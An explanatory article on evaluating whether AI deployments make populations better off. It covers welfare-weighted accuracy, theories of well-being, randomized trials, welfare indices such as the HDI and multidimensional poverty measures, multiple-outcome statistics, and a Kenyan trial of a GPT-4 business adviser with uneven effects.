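# Measuring whether an AI deployment improves welfare across a whole population

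## What it means for a population to be better off, and why accuracy does not show it

Measuring the welfare effect of an AI deployment means finding out whether people's lives go better because an organisation put an AI system into use. The deployment may be software that sorts patients in an emergency department, a score that flags pupils likely to leave school early, or a chatbot with millions of users. An outcome is a change in people's lives, for instance in their health, learning, income or loneliness. Accuracy, speed and fluency are properties of the system's output, not outcomes, and a developer can measure them without involving any users. The subject draws on philosophy to define a good life, on welfare economics to add up many people's gains and losses, and on the evaluation of medicines and anti-poverty programmes to work out what caused what.

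### Accuracy and harm

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI models that sort arriving patients into "urgent" and "can wait", and tries both on the same 100 patients. Model A makes 5 errors and Model B makes 10, so A is 95% accurate and B is 90% accurate. All of A's errors are missed emergencies, such as a heart attack sent to the waiting room. All of B's errors are needless visits, in which a doctor rushed to see someone with a minor complaint. If a missed emergency does 100 units of harm and a needless visit does 5, then A, the more accurate model, does 500 units of harm and B does 50.

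The values of 100 and 5 are debatable, but B is better whenever a missed emergency is more than twice as bad as a needless visit. An accuracy score does not show this because it counts every error equally.

Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, put the point formally. Each user has a value $v$ for receiving a correct prediction, and the welfare that a classifier $h$ produces is the average of that value over the population, counting only the people for whom it is right:

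$$W(h) = E\big[\,v \cdot 1\{y = h(x)\}\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is what the system knows about a person, $y$ is the truth about them, and the term in braces equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. If $v = 1$ for everybody, $W$ is ordinary accuracy. A developer who trains for accuracy therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that everyone gains equally from a correct answer. Sadi and colleagues construct a case in which the most accurate classifier yields arbitrarily bad welfare. Asking people for their $v$ does not work, since everyone has a reason to report the maximum. Sadi and colleagues instead propose an auction in which bidding honestly is the best strategy. In their experiments, which used real data but simulated values of $v$, welfare often rose with little loss of accuracy.

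Even when the weights are right, a prediction helps nobody until somebody acts on it. Wisconsin's education department runs a Dropout Early Warning System that scores pupils in grades 5 to 8 on their chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) analyses nearly a decade of its data. The scores predicted graduation well. About 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, against 70% of those labelled high-risk and roughly 90% across the state. To find out whether the labels helped anyone, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off. A higher-risk label appeared to raise on-time graduation by 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12, so the system may have done real good or none. They also argue that school and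 district data alone would have identified pupils to help just as well. In their view, pupils at the five schools that produce a tenth of the state's dropouts lack well-resourced schools, not identification.

Sometimes predictions don't even change decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly chose caseworkers to receive a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. By contrast, the same survey cites a six-year randomized trial in which data-driven advising raised graduation at Georgia State University by 7 percentage points. You could not have told in advance from accuracy figures which of the two would help.

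### Three accounts of welfare

The triage example uses "units of harm" without defining what is harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as what is ultimately good for a person, and sorts theories of it into those based on pleasure, desire, and a list of objective goods. People who measure welfare use three closely related ideas.

On the preference account, a person is better off when she gets more of what she wants. Economists often infer wants from choices, as *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) notes. An evaluator using this account would look at whether people choose the AI system over the alternatives, what they would pay for it, or how much they would have to be paid to give it up. The standard objection is that people adapt their wants to their circumstances, so someone who has never had a doctor within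 reach may place little value on a service that could save her life. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* treats adaptation as a problem for happiness accounts as well.

Subjective well-being is people's own report of things like life satisfaction, mood and loneliness. It is cheap to collect and needs no theory of what people ought to want. One objection to relying on it comes from the experience machine, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous. The machine would give anyone who plugged in a lifetime of pleasant but simulated experiences. Most people dislike the idea, and the main reason they give, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), is that they want to do things in the actual world, not just seem to do them. This worry is more realistic than it once was, because a companion chatbot could lift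 a user's mood scores while her friendships lapse.

The capability account, which the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen first set out in the 1980s, judges a life by the valuable "beings and doings", such as good health or loving relationships, to which a person has real access (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Sen's Capability Approach*). Resources alone are not enough to judge by, because people differ in what they can do with them. A text chatbot, for example, is of little use to a farmer who cannot read. An evaluator would ask whether people can now read, reach a clinic, find work or take part in local life, whether or not they choose to. This is difficult because surveys record what people do far more easily than what they could have done, and somebody has to decide which capabilities to include. Sen recognised the tension between a measure's relevance and its usability,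 writing that "Relevance wants us to be ambitious; usability urges restraint" (quoted in the background note *Capability approach*).

The choice among accounts of welfare can change which population counts as better off. The Conversation's *How do we measure well-being* reproduces a ranking of 18 European countries in 2010 by the Belgian economists Koen Decancq and Erik Schokkaert. Denmark comes first on life satisfaction but is outside the top five on average income. The Netherlands is third on income but outside the top five on both life satisfaction and "equivalent income", which also takes account of health, unemployment, safety and the quality of social life. Economists have not settled on one account. Fleurbaey (2008), in *Beyond GDP*, reviewed the candidates for replacing national income as a measure of welfare and concluded that three broad families deserved exploring. For an AI deployment,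 it is probably sensible to measure outcomes that matter on more than one account, and to say so when they point in different directions.

### Better off than what?

On any of these accounts, "better off" is a comparison, and people often make the wrong one. Suppose an agency offers maize growers in one district a free chatbot that gives farming advice. Growers who use it earn $620 after costs that season, while non-users earn $500. The $120 difference is not the chatbot's effect, because users tend to own better phones and larger plots and would have earned more than their neighbours anyway. The right comparison is with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people without the deployment.

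Write $Y(1)$ for a farmer's income with access to the chatbot and $Y(0)$ for the same farmer's income without it. The average treatment effect is the mean of the difference, $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$. Nobody can observe both incomes for one farmer, since each farmer lives through only one of the two seasons. What the agency can see is the gap between users and non-users, and that gap has two parts:

$$E[Y \mid \text{user}] - E[Y \mid \text{non-user}] = \underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0) \mid \text{user}]}_{\text{effect on users}} + \underbrace{E[Y(0) \mid \text{user}] - E[Y(0) \mid \text{non-user}]}_{\text{difference that existed anyway}}$$

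If the users would have earned $620 without the chatbot, the effect on them is zero and all $120 belongs to the final term.

A randomized trial removes that term because the agency draws lots to decide which farmers get access. Since access doesn't depend on phones or plots, the two groups have the same average $Y(0)$ apart from chance differences, which shrink as the groups grow. The difference in average income between the groups is then an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect. If half the district's farmers are the kind who would take up the chatbot, both groups would earn about $560 on average without it, and the $120 disappears. The lottery measures the effect of offering the chatbot, not of using it, since some farmers with access will never open it. A government deciding whether to offer the chatbot usually needs to know the effect of offering it.

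Comparing the same people before and after a launch can make a harmful system look beneficial. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) gives a hypothetical case in which outcomes are higher after a system's launch than before it. But outcomes had already been rising, and after the launch they were lower than they would have been if the earlier trend had continued.

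The evaluator also has to decide what people would have without the deployment, which is seldom nothing. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) lists a static chatbot, a human teacher and a paper-based process as possible comparisons. If the maize district already has a good radio programme for farmers, the chatbot has to help them more than the programme does.

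The average effect can also be positive while some people lose. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) distinguishes a higher total from "uplift", where every type of person does better with the system than they would alone.

### Whose welfare counts

A trial among users measures effects on users, who may be a small part of the population a deployment affects. When a court, hospital or school adopts a system, its users are the judges, doctors and teachers. The defendants, patients and pupils do not use it, and as Liu and colleagues point out, they typically far outnumber the people making the decisions.

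Consumer products affect non-users by other routes. If the maize chatbot did raise harvests across the district, the local price of maize might fall. Growers without a phone would then earn less than before, while families who buy their maize would gain. The agency might also dismiss the officers who used to visit farms, and their lost wages should be counted too. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) places such effects at the level of society, as distinct from the model or the organisation using it. They include displaced workers, who keeps access to higher-quality services, and the distribution of AI's carbon emissions.

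A deployment can also affect people later. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a theoretical model in which AI advice improves individual decisions but erodes the general knowledge that a society shares. The gains outweigh this loss until the AI's accuracy passes a threshold, after which a more accurate AI makes society worse off. The result depends on how far people cut back their own effort and on an assumption that different kinds of knowledge complement each other, so for now it is only a hypothesis to test. If the effect is real, a one-season trial could not detect it, because farmers with and without the chatbot would draw on the same shrinking stock of knowledge.

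### Four levels of evaluation

Part of the confusion comes from the word "evaluation". Engineers use it for quick benchmark tests of a model, while development economists use it for painstaking studies such as randomized trials, as The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* notes. The Agency Fund, which finances social programmes, worked on a framework that covers both with the Center for Global Development, a think tank, and J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomized evaluations. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, by Abrol, Chia and colleagues, sets out the original version. The table follows the Center for Global Development's 2026 edition, which draws on 30 experts.

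| Level | Question | Who leads | Minimum evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Engineers | Score it on 30–50 or more model exchanges, with at least one safety measure |
| Product | Does the product engage and retain users? | Product managers | Log use automatically, track first and repeated use, test improvements |
| User | Does it change users' thoughts, feelings and behaviour? | User researchers and behavioural scientists | Combine a behavioural measure with a short self-report, an early warning of harm and a check outside the product |
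| Impact | Does it improve outcomes such as learning, illness or income? | Economists and other social scientists, ideally independent | Compare against a counterfactual with a large enough sample, fix the product version, record costs |

The maize chatbot shows how a product can pass three levels of evaluation and fail the last. It passes model evaluation because agronomists judge 92% of its answers sound, and product evaluation because six in ten of the farmers who sign up return every week. At the user level, seven in ten say they have acted on its advice, and field visits confirm that they are spreading more fertiliser. The agency then runs its lottery for access. Households with access grow $30 more maize on average than households without it, but they also spend $30 more on fertiliser. Their incomes are the same, and they are arguably worse off if the spreading takes several extra days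 of work. Before the trial, nobody had compared the cost of the fertiliser with the value of the extra maize.

FarmerChat, built by the organisation Digital Green, is just short of that last step. It has advised around 1.6 million smallholder farmers in six countries. According to the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote, further training raised the system's average recall on one crop-advice benchmark from 0.26 to above 0.5, and dropping a long registration form increased completed sign-ups by 21%. In a survey of Kenyan users, about seven in ten reported taking practical action on their farms because of its advice. According to the article, such self-reports cannot replace a randomized trial, and Digital Green has trials under way with the International Food Policy Research Institute and the University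 of Bordeaux.

Evaluators disagree about when to run the impact evaluation. Abrol and colleagues advise funders against demanding one too early, since an unreliable or unused product is unlikely to improve anyone's life and the earlier checks are cheap. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* proposes running one once the model and product work as expected, to get a baseline. The team then improves the product through quick experiments and repeats the impact evaluation when enough has changed. The maize case favours IDinsight's approach, because an early trial would have exposed the fertiliser problem before the agency spent a year raising the number of farmers who return each week. The drawback is that an early trial tests a version that may soon be out of date.

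Wilder and Zhou make a similar complaint about their own field, machine learning. They argue that conferences on AI for social impact most readily reward projects that both invent a method and deploy it, so researchers come to see deployment as the goal and face little pressure to show that it helped. They want field trials to meet the standards of medicine and economics, with researchers publishing their analysis plan before collecting data, checking that the sample is large enough to detect a plausible effect, and justifying their choice of outcome. Justifying the outcome matters most for welfare, because teams often measure whatever the platform already records. A health-messaging project, for example, may report engagement with its messages because people's later health is harder to track. Wilder and Zhou ask less of small pilots, provided researchers do not use them to make claims about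 impact. In its *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026), J-PAL still described completed studies of AI's effect on people's lives as scarce.

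## Judging many outcomes at once: dashboards and indices

The outcomes an evaluator has justified measuring may move in opposite directions. The evaluator can report them side by side in a dashboard or combine them into one number, called an index, using stated weights. Governments face the same choice when they assess whether a whole country is doing better, and most of the theory comes from that work.

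### From GDP to 31 indicators

*Counting What Counts* (2026) is the latest large attempt to judge many outcomes at once. The 14 specialists of the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP wrote it for the UN Secretary-General and published it in May. UN member states had asked for a short list of indicators to complement gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces.

The group uses AI as an example of what GDP leaves out. AI may speed up productivity growth and may at the same time cause mass unemployment and spread new weapons, so the group calls it "myopic" to judge AI by its contribution to GDP alone. GDP also largely omits the value of free digital services, so a chatbot that millions of people use without paying could do a lot of good or harm and barely affect GDP.

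The proposed dashboard has 31 indicators in four components.

| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Conflict deaths, discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Healthy life expectancy, pupils' reading and mathematics, life satisfaction, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Income inequality, poverty, overlapping deprivations |
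| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Young people outside work and education, trust in others, natural assets |

Close to half of the indicators come from the UN's existing Sustainable Development Goals, so most countries can start with data they already collect. The group deliberately left out things that merely enable progress, such as technological capacity, so the spread of AI does not in itself count as progress on this dashboard.

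Someone evaluating a single AI deployment can use the same list of indicators but not the national figures. Several of the indicators are published two to four years late, by which time the developer will probably have replaced the model. A national average also doesn't show what would have happened without the deployment.

The group chose a dashboard because it shows where a country is strong or weak, and so where to act. The main drawback, which the group concedes, is that a dashboard cannot show whether the country is better off overall when one indicator improves and another deteriorates. The group therefore also wants a few headline numbers, but its members could not agree on which. One of its two examples adjusts household income for inequality. The other makes the same adjustment, then reduces the result wherever health, the environment or another dimension falls short of a benchmark.

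A commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi had reached a similar conclusion in 2009. It said that dashboards lack "the powerful attraction of a single headline figure", and that the weights in composite indices have normative implications that are "seldom made explicit or justified". It recommended that statistical offices publish the data other people would need to build different indices.

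Fleurbaey (2026), who advised the UN group, argues in *On dashboards and indicators* that dashboards and indices belong together, because nobody makes consistent decisions from a dashboard without ranking its dimensions, whether or not they write the ranking down. For example, a school board might be considering two AI tutors. Tutor A raises test scores by 0.20 standard deviations (SD, the typical spread of an outcome among people) and cuts the time pupils spend with friends by 0.10 SD. Tutor B raises scores by 0.10 SD and cuts time with friends by the same 0.10 SD. If the board uses the dashboard to accept A and reject B, it has implicitly used an index that gives test scores between a third and a half of the total weight.

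An index without a dashboard is not much use either, because when the number falls people will want to know why. Fleurbaey would build the index first, from a theory of welfare, and then break it down into a dashboard. The UN group started with the dashboard, which may be why it got stuck on the headline number. Fleurbaey also doubts that one index can serve a society that disagrees about ethics, and would publish one for each main school of thought. A utilitarian might want average life satisfaction, while someone who cares about equal opportunity would compare people from different backgrounds. An AI tutor that helped the children of graduates most could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

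### The Human Development Index and its hidden prices

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the best-known index of this kind, the Human Development Index (HDI), since 1990. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set out the calculation. Each indicator first becomes a score between 0 and 1, according to where it lies between a fixed minimum and maximum:

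$$I = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{minimum}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}$$

Life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years and income per person from \$100 to \$75,000. Income enters as a logarithm, because an extra dollar does less for someone who already has many. The education score is the average of two schooling measures. The HDI is then the geometric mean of the three scores:

$$\text{HDI} = (I_{\text{health}} \times I_{\text{education}} \times I_{\text{income}})^{1/3}$$

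Benin had a life expectancy of 60.8 years in 2023, which gives a health score of $(60.8-20)/(85-20) = 0.628$. Its education score was 0.396, and its income score was 0.550, based on income of \$3,806 a person. The cube root of the three scores' product is 0.515, which UNDP classes as low human development.

Until 2010, UNDP used the ordinary average of the three scores, so a country could make up for a very low education score with a high income score. The geometric mean that replaced it makes this harder. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.62.

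Any such formula puts a price on a year of life, whether or not its designers meant it to. To find the price, raise life expectancy by one year and ask how far income must fall to leave the HDI where it was. For small changes, the proportional fall in income per extra year is

$$\frac{\ln(\text{income}) - \ln(100)}{\text{life expectancy} - 20}$$

In the index, an extra year of life in Benin offsets a fall in income of about 8.3%, or roughly \$320 a person. *A Simple Measure of Human Development* (Ghislandi, Sanderson and Scherbov, 2018) gives equivalent figures of 9.3% for Austria and 6.2% for Haiti. The Austrian figure comes to about \$4,000 a person, so the index values a year of life at more than twelve times as many dollars in Austria as in Benin.

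In the most striking case, which Ghislandi and colleagues credit to the economist Martin Ravallion, Zimbabwe in 2010 could have raised its HDI more by adding 52 cents to each person's annual income than by adding a year to everyone's life. Zimbabwe's income was then barely above the index's minimum, where the logarithmic score is close to zero and a tiny absolute gain is a huge proportional one. UNDP later set the minimum at \$100, which makes such extremes less likely but doesn't remove the underlying pattern.

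Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, showed that the switch to the geometric mean had cut the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that most users would not realise it. The new formula also valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, UNDP's reports had never explicitly discussed these tradeoffs. Even the older formula valued a year of life at far more dollars in rich countries, because it set the value at about 10% of income everywhere. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, still prefers the older formula because a given gain in life expectancy adds the same amount to every country's score.

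The HDI is poorly suited to judging an AI system because even large gains barely move it. If a medical chatbot added a month to life expectancy across the whole of Benin, which would be a remarkable achievement, the country's HDI would rise by about 0.0004, and UNDP reports the index to three decimal places. The global index rose by only 0.001 in 2025, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026). Anyone who builds an index for a deployment should work out the exchange rates its weights imply between outcomes and check that they are willing to defend them.

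### When the same people lose twice

If 50 people in a village of 100 lack schooling and 50 lack health care, a dashboard shows 50% for each. These figures are the same whether half the villagers lack both and the other half lack neither, or everyone lacks exactly one, though most people would regard these as very different situations.

The HDI also can't show whether the same people do badly on several outcomes, because it starts from national averages. UNDP's inequality-adjusted version lowers each dimension's score according to how unequally it is distributed, but it can't show this overlap either. Detecting overlap requires a single survey that records every outcome for each person, and many countries don't have one.

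Sabina Alkire and James Foster designed a measure that uses such data. First decide, for each person and each indicator, whether the person is deprived. Then add up the weights of the indicators in which person $i$ is deprived to get a score $c_i$ between 0 and 1. Anyone whose score reaches a cut-off $k$ counts as poor. If $q$ of the $n$ people are poor, then

$$H = \frac{q}{n}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i\ \text{poor}} c_i, \qquad M = H \times A$$

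$H$ is the share of people who are poor, $A$ is the average share of deprivations that poor people suffer, and $M$ is the index. With equal weights on schooling and health care, the two villages compare like this:

| | Same 50 people lack both | Each person lacks one |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| $M$, if "poor" means lacking both | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0 |
| $M$, if "poor" means lacking at least one | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 |

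As the last row shows, if a single deprivation is enough to count someone as poor, $M$ is the weighted average of the dashboard's figures and doesn't reflect how deprivations overlap. $H$ and $A$ still differ between the villages, so it is worth publishing all three.

The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which UNDP produces with the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, counts a household as poor if it is deprived in at least a third of ten weighted indicators of health, education and living standards. UNDP illustrates it with four invented households containing 20 people. Three of the households, with 16 members, are poor, so $H$ is 0.80. They are deprived in 56.3% of the weighted indicators on average, so $M$ is 0.45. The fourth household has lost a child and cooks with a dirty fuel such as wood or dung, but it is deprived in only 22.2% of the weighted indicators. Giving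 that household a clean stove would not change the index. An evaluator who used the index alone would miss any benefit to people just below the cut-off.

UNDP uses the measure to track poverty, and its latest report finds the first increase in the number of multidimensionally poor people since the series started in 2010, according to Xinhua's *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026).

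The same count works as an outcome in a trial. Evaluators of an AI tutor could record whether each pupil is failing mathematics, whether they feel lonely most days and whether they sleep too little, then compare the share with two or more of these problems among pupils with and without access. The average effects might look harmless even if the tutor pushed a minority of already struggling pupils into a second difficulty. Evaluators have to plan in advance to measure all three problems in the same pupils, because they cannot detect this effect from separate surveys of different pupils.

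### The dispute over weights

Ravallion's objection to the HDI also applies to the poverty index. In UNDP's version, a child's death has a weight of one sixth. A dirt floor, a wood stove and a near-total lack of household goods have weights of one eighteenth each, so together they count for as much as the death. Probably no parent would agree with that weighting. In *On Multidimensional Indices of Poverty* (2011), Ravallion argued for a set of separate, credible measures instead of one composite. He thought that market prices, where they exist, are a better guide to weights than an analyst's choice. Without a market, the analyst has no good basis for choosing a weight, and combining the measures into one number conceals this.

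Alkire and Foster replied the same year in *Understandings and Misunderstandings of Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*. They pointed out that users of their method must choose the weights themselves, and can do so through public debate, surveys or expert judgement. Prices are a poor substitute, since nobody sells literacy or survival, and a market price need not reflect what a good does for a poor person's life. Separate measures also don't show which people are deprived in several ways at once. And users can always break the index down by indicator, which gives them the same information as a dashboard. When Alkire and her colleagues later gave a single dimension half the weight, most comparisons between countries came out the same way.

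Alkire and Foster are right about overlap, since separate averages cannot show whether the same people are badly off in several ways at once. Ravallion has the better case on weights, because publishing a weight does not justify it. The UN group's review of methods describes problems with each way of choosing weights. It describes the HDI's equal weights as transparent but "essentially arbitrary". Statistical techniques that derive weights from patterns in the data leave the value judgements implicit. Expert panels depend on who is included, and people's own preferences are difficult to elicit. The practical solution for an evaluator is to report the range of weights over which the conclusion holds. If a deployment comes out ahead under any weights a reasonable person might choose, the decision does not depend on settling the dispute.

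### Equivalent income

Fleurbaey's preferred approach takes the weights from the people concerned. It uses each person's equivalent income, which is the income that, combined with good health and other normal circumstances, the person would find exactly as good as their present situation. If a woman earns \$500 a month and has painful arthritis, but would find \$400 with healthy joints just as good, her equivalent income is \$400.

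Fleurbaey gives a general formula. If income enters as a logarithm and health is the only other dimension, it reduces to

$$u = \text{income} \times e^{\,w\,(h - h^*)}$$

where $h$ is her health, $h^*$ is the reference level of good health and $w$ is the weight she puts on health relative to income. Suppose health runs from 0 to 1, the reference is 1 and $w$ is 0.5. With an income of \$500 and health of 0.6, her equivalent income is \$409. An AI physiotherapy coach that raised her health to 0.8 would bring it to \$452. Her pay has not changed, but she is better off by the equivalent of \$43 a month.

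Two people can have different values of $w$, so a stiff finger can count for more for a violinist than for a night watchman. The result also has meaningful units, unlike an index score of 0.515. Only the relative weights matter, so an analyst does not need to set the minimum and maximum of each scale as UNDP does.

The method has problems of its own. Someone must choose the reference level $h^*$, and the choice affects who counts as badly off. Setting the weights requires evidence on the trade-offs people would make. The UN group, whose second headline option follows the same logic, says that good estimates exist for life expectancy but not yet for several other dimensions. People who have adapted to poor health may also understate what they would give up to be well. The same improvement would be worth \$430 a month to a woman earning \$5,000. A plain sum of equivalent incomes would therefore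 favour helping the rich, unless the analyst adds inequality aversion, an explicit preference for gains to people who are worse off.

### How trials handle many outcomes

Randomized trials have their own kind of index, usually an average of standardised outcomes. Jeffrey Kling, Jeffrey Liebman and Lawrence Katz made it popular with *Experimental Analysis of Neighborhood Effects* (2007), a study of an American programme that used a lottery to offer housing vouchers to families in high-poverty public housing. They turned each outcome so that higher meant better, subtracted the control group's mean and divided by the control group's SD. The index for each person is the simple average of the results:

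$$z_{ij} = \frac{y_{ij} - \bar{y}_j^{\,\text{control}}}{s_j^{\,\text{control}}}, \qquad \text{index}_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} z_{ij}$$

Averaging reduces noise, so the index can detect a consistent pattern of small effects that no single outcome would show reliably. It can also hide effects that offset each other. Four to seven years after the housing voucher lottery, Kling and his co-authors found clear mental health benefits for adults and teenage girls, but no significant overall effect on adults' economic self-sufficiency. Among teenagers, gains for girls in education and behaviour offset losses for boys, so an average over all teenagers would have suggested that the vouchers had little effect.

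Tutor A shows how much depends on the weights. If test scores get weight $w$ and time with friends gets the rest, the effect on the index is

$$0.20\,w - 0.10\,(1 - w)$$

This is positive only if $w$ is greater than one third. With equal weights, the tutor improves the index by 0.05 SD. A parent who thinks friendship matters more than twice as much as test scores would conclude from the same data that the tutor does harm.

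Dividing by the SD implicitly adds a second set of weights. If time with friends has an SD of six hours a week, the loss of 0.10 SD is 36 minutes. In a district where pupils' social lives are more alike and the SD is three hours, the same 36 minutes is 0.20 SD. The index then shows a net gain from the tutor only if test scores get more than half the weight, although each pupil has gained and lost the same amounts as before. Evaluators should therefore report the change in hours as well as in SDs.

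Michael Anderson's *Multiple Inference and Gender Differences in the Effects of Early Intervention* (2008) uses an average that gives less weight to outcomes that closely track one another, because they add little new information. Suppose mathematics, reading and science scores each rise by 0.20 SD and time with friends falls by 0.10 SD. If the three tests correlate at 0.8 with each other and not at all with time with friends, a simple average gives the tests 75% of the weight and Anderson's gives them 54%. The tutor's effect on the index is then 0.06 SD instead of 0.125 SD. Anderson's method limits how much a team can inflate its result by adding near-duplicate tests. But the correlations don't measure how much each outcome matters to a child, so evaluators still have to justify the weights.

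Indices also reduce the risk of false positives from testing many outcomes. By convention, researchers call an effect statistically significant if its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large when the treatment does nothing, is below 5%. If a product has no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, a trial that tests them all still has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect. An index replaces those 20 tests with one. Researchers can also name one or two primary outcomes in a public registry before collecting data, so that nobody can choose the flattering results afterwards. This is also a weighting decision, because if the tutor's developers register test scores as their only primary outcome, friendship gets zero weight in the headline result.

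Researchers who want to test each outcome separately can require stronger evidence for each. Suppose a trial of the tutor yields the five p-values below.

| Outcome | p-value | Uncorrected | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores (better) | 0.004 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attendance (better) | 0.012 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Homework (better) | 0.030 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
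| Time with friends (worse) | 0.041 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sleep (worse) | 0.200 | No | No | No | No |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with five tests each p-value must be below 0.01. Holm's version starts with the same threshold for the smallest p-value, then relaxes it for each larger one (0.05/5, then 0.05/4, and so on), stopping at the first failure. Both limit the chance of even one false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the effects declared significant, which is a looser standard. It compares the ranked p-values with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and counts as significant every result up to the last one that passes.

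The one harm that was statistically significant is no longer significant after any of the three corrections. The corrections are meant to keep researchers from claiming benefits that aren't there, but they can also hide a product's harmful side effects. For possible harms, it is probably better to publish the uncorrected estimate with its confidence interval and state the largest loss in that interval.

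### Indices made for AI

A few researchers have proposed well-being measures specifically for AI. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, score six dimensions of well-being: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They combine the scores with weights that add up to 1, and divide the change in the total $F$ by the resources $C$ that an organisation spent, to get a "return on flourishing":

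$$\text{RoF} = \frac{F_{t+1} - F_t}{C_t}$$

Taken literally, this is a before-and-after comparison. Elsewhere, Ruan and colleagues ask for a comparison with a counterfactual, which is the version to use.

Their more useful contribution is to limit which harms a high index score can offset. They propose that an organisation expand an AI system only if the total return is positive, no dimension falls below an agreed floor, no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss, the result holds under different weights and assumptions, and no feasible alternative does better. In their invented example, a company introduces generative AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers report less autonomy, security and meaning in their work. An ordinary business case would count this as a success, but the proposed rules would require the company to redesign the system and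 test it again. A floor on time with friends would set a similar limit for tutor A, and a school board may find a floor easier to agree on than a weight.

Ruan and colleagues state that nobody has yet validated the framework in a field trial or randomized evaluation, and that its weights have not been empirically calibrated. They also describe the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has covered 28 models and combines seven dimensions with a geometric mean, as the HDI does. That benchmark evaluates models by scoring the text they produce, so it does not measure whether any user's life improved.

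The engineering association IEEE published an older proposal, its recommended practice 7010, in 2020. Under it, developers identify who a system affects, choose indicators from a dozen areas such as health, work, community and life satisfaction, collect data before and after release, and revise the system in response. The result is a dashboard, with no formula for combining the indicators into a single score. It is unclear whether any organisation has applied the whole procedure to a live system and published the results. Chatbot trials have instead used general-purpose scales. One trial that Ruan and colleagues review compared text and voice chatbots using established measures of loneliness and social contact, but it had no group without a chatbot.

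## Counting who gains and who loses

An index can combine one person's health, schooling and income, but the evaluator still has to combine results across people. Gains and losses cancel in an average treatment effect, so a result near zero can mean that a deployment did nothing or that it helped some people and hurt others. The second seems to have happened in a trial in Kenya.

### The Kenyan business adviser

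Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly split 640 small business owners into two groups. Their businesses included poultry farms, fast-food joints and computer shops, and the typical owner was 26 and had been trading for a year. Half of the owners got free use of an adviser built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which answered each question over WhatsApp with three to five suggestions. The other half got links to standard business training guides, which owners rarely use. Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed both groups four times and combined their weekly and monthly revenue and profit into an index.

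The researchers detected no average effect. The 2024 working paper's estimate was 0.05 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. But according to the version published in *Management Science*, owners whose businesses had been below the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser. Owners above the median may have done over 15% better.

Low and high performers used the adviser in much the same way. On average, owners with access sent about 17 messages and received about 24 suggestions. The two groups asked about similar topics, and a machine-learning model classified owners as low or high performers from their questions with 49% accuracy, no better than guessing. The groups differed in the advice they acted on. About 41% of low performers without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business, and access raised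 that share by 12 percentage points. Discounts reduce a shop's revenue if it sells no more than before. High performers with access were no more likely than those without it to mention discounts, but they more often described changes that suited their own business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts.

Otis and colleagues describe this text analysis as exploratory, so the explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it directly. They had warned users that some advice might be wrong and that they should choose carefully, but this evidently was not enough. An evaluator who rated only the quality of the advice would have missed the problem, because both groups received similar advice.

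Testing many subgroups produces false positives, just as testing many outcomes does, but the researchers had registered the comparison between low and high performers in advance. It was one of three planned splits, and the other two, by gender and by previous use of ChatGPT, showed no clear difference. The researchers also tested directly whether the effects on low and high performers differed. A direct test is needed because one group's effect can be statistically significant and the other's not, even when the two effects are almost the same size.

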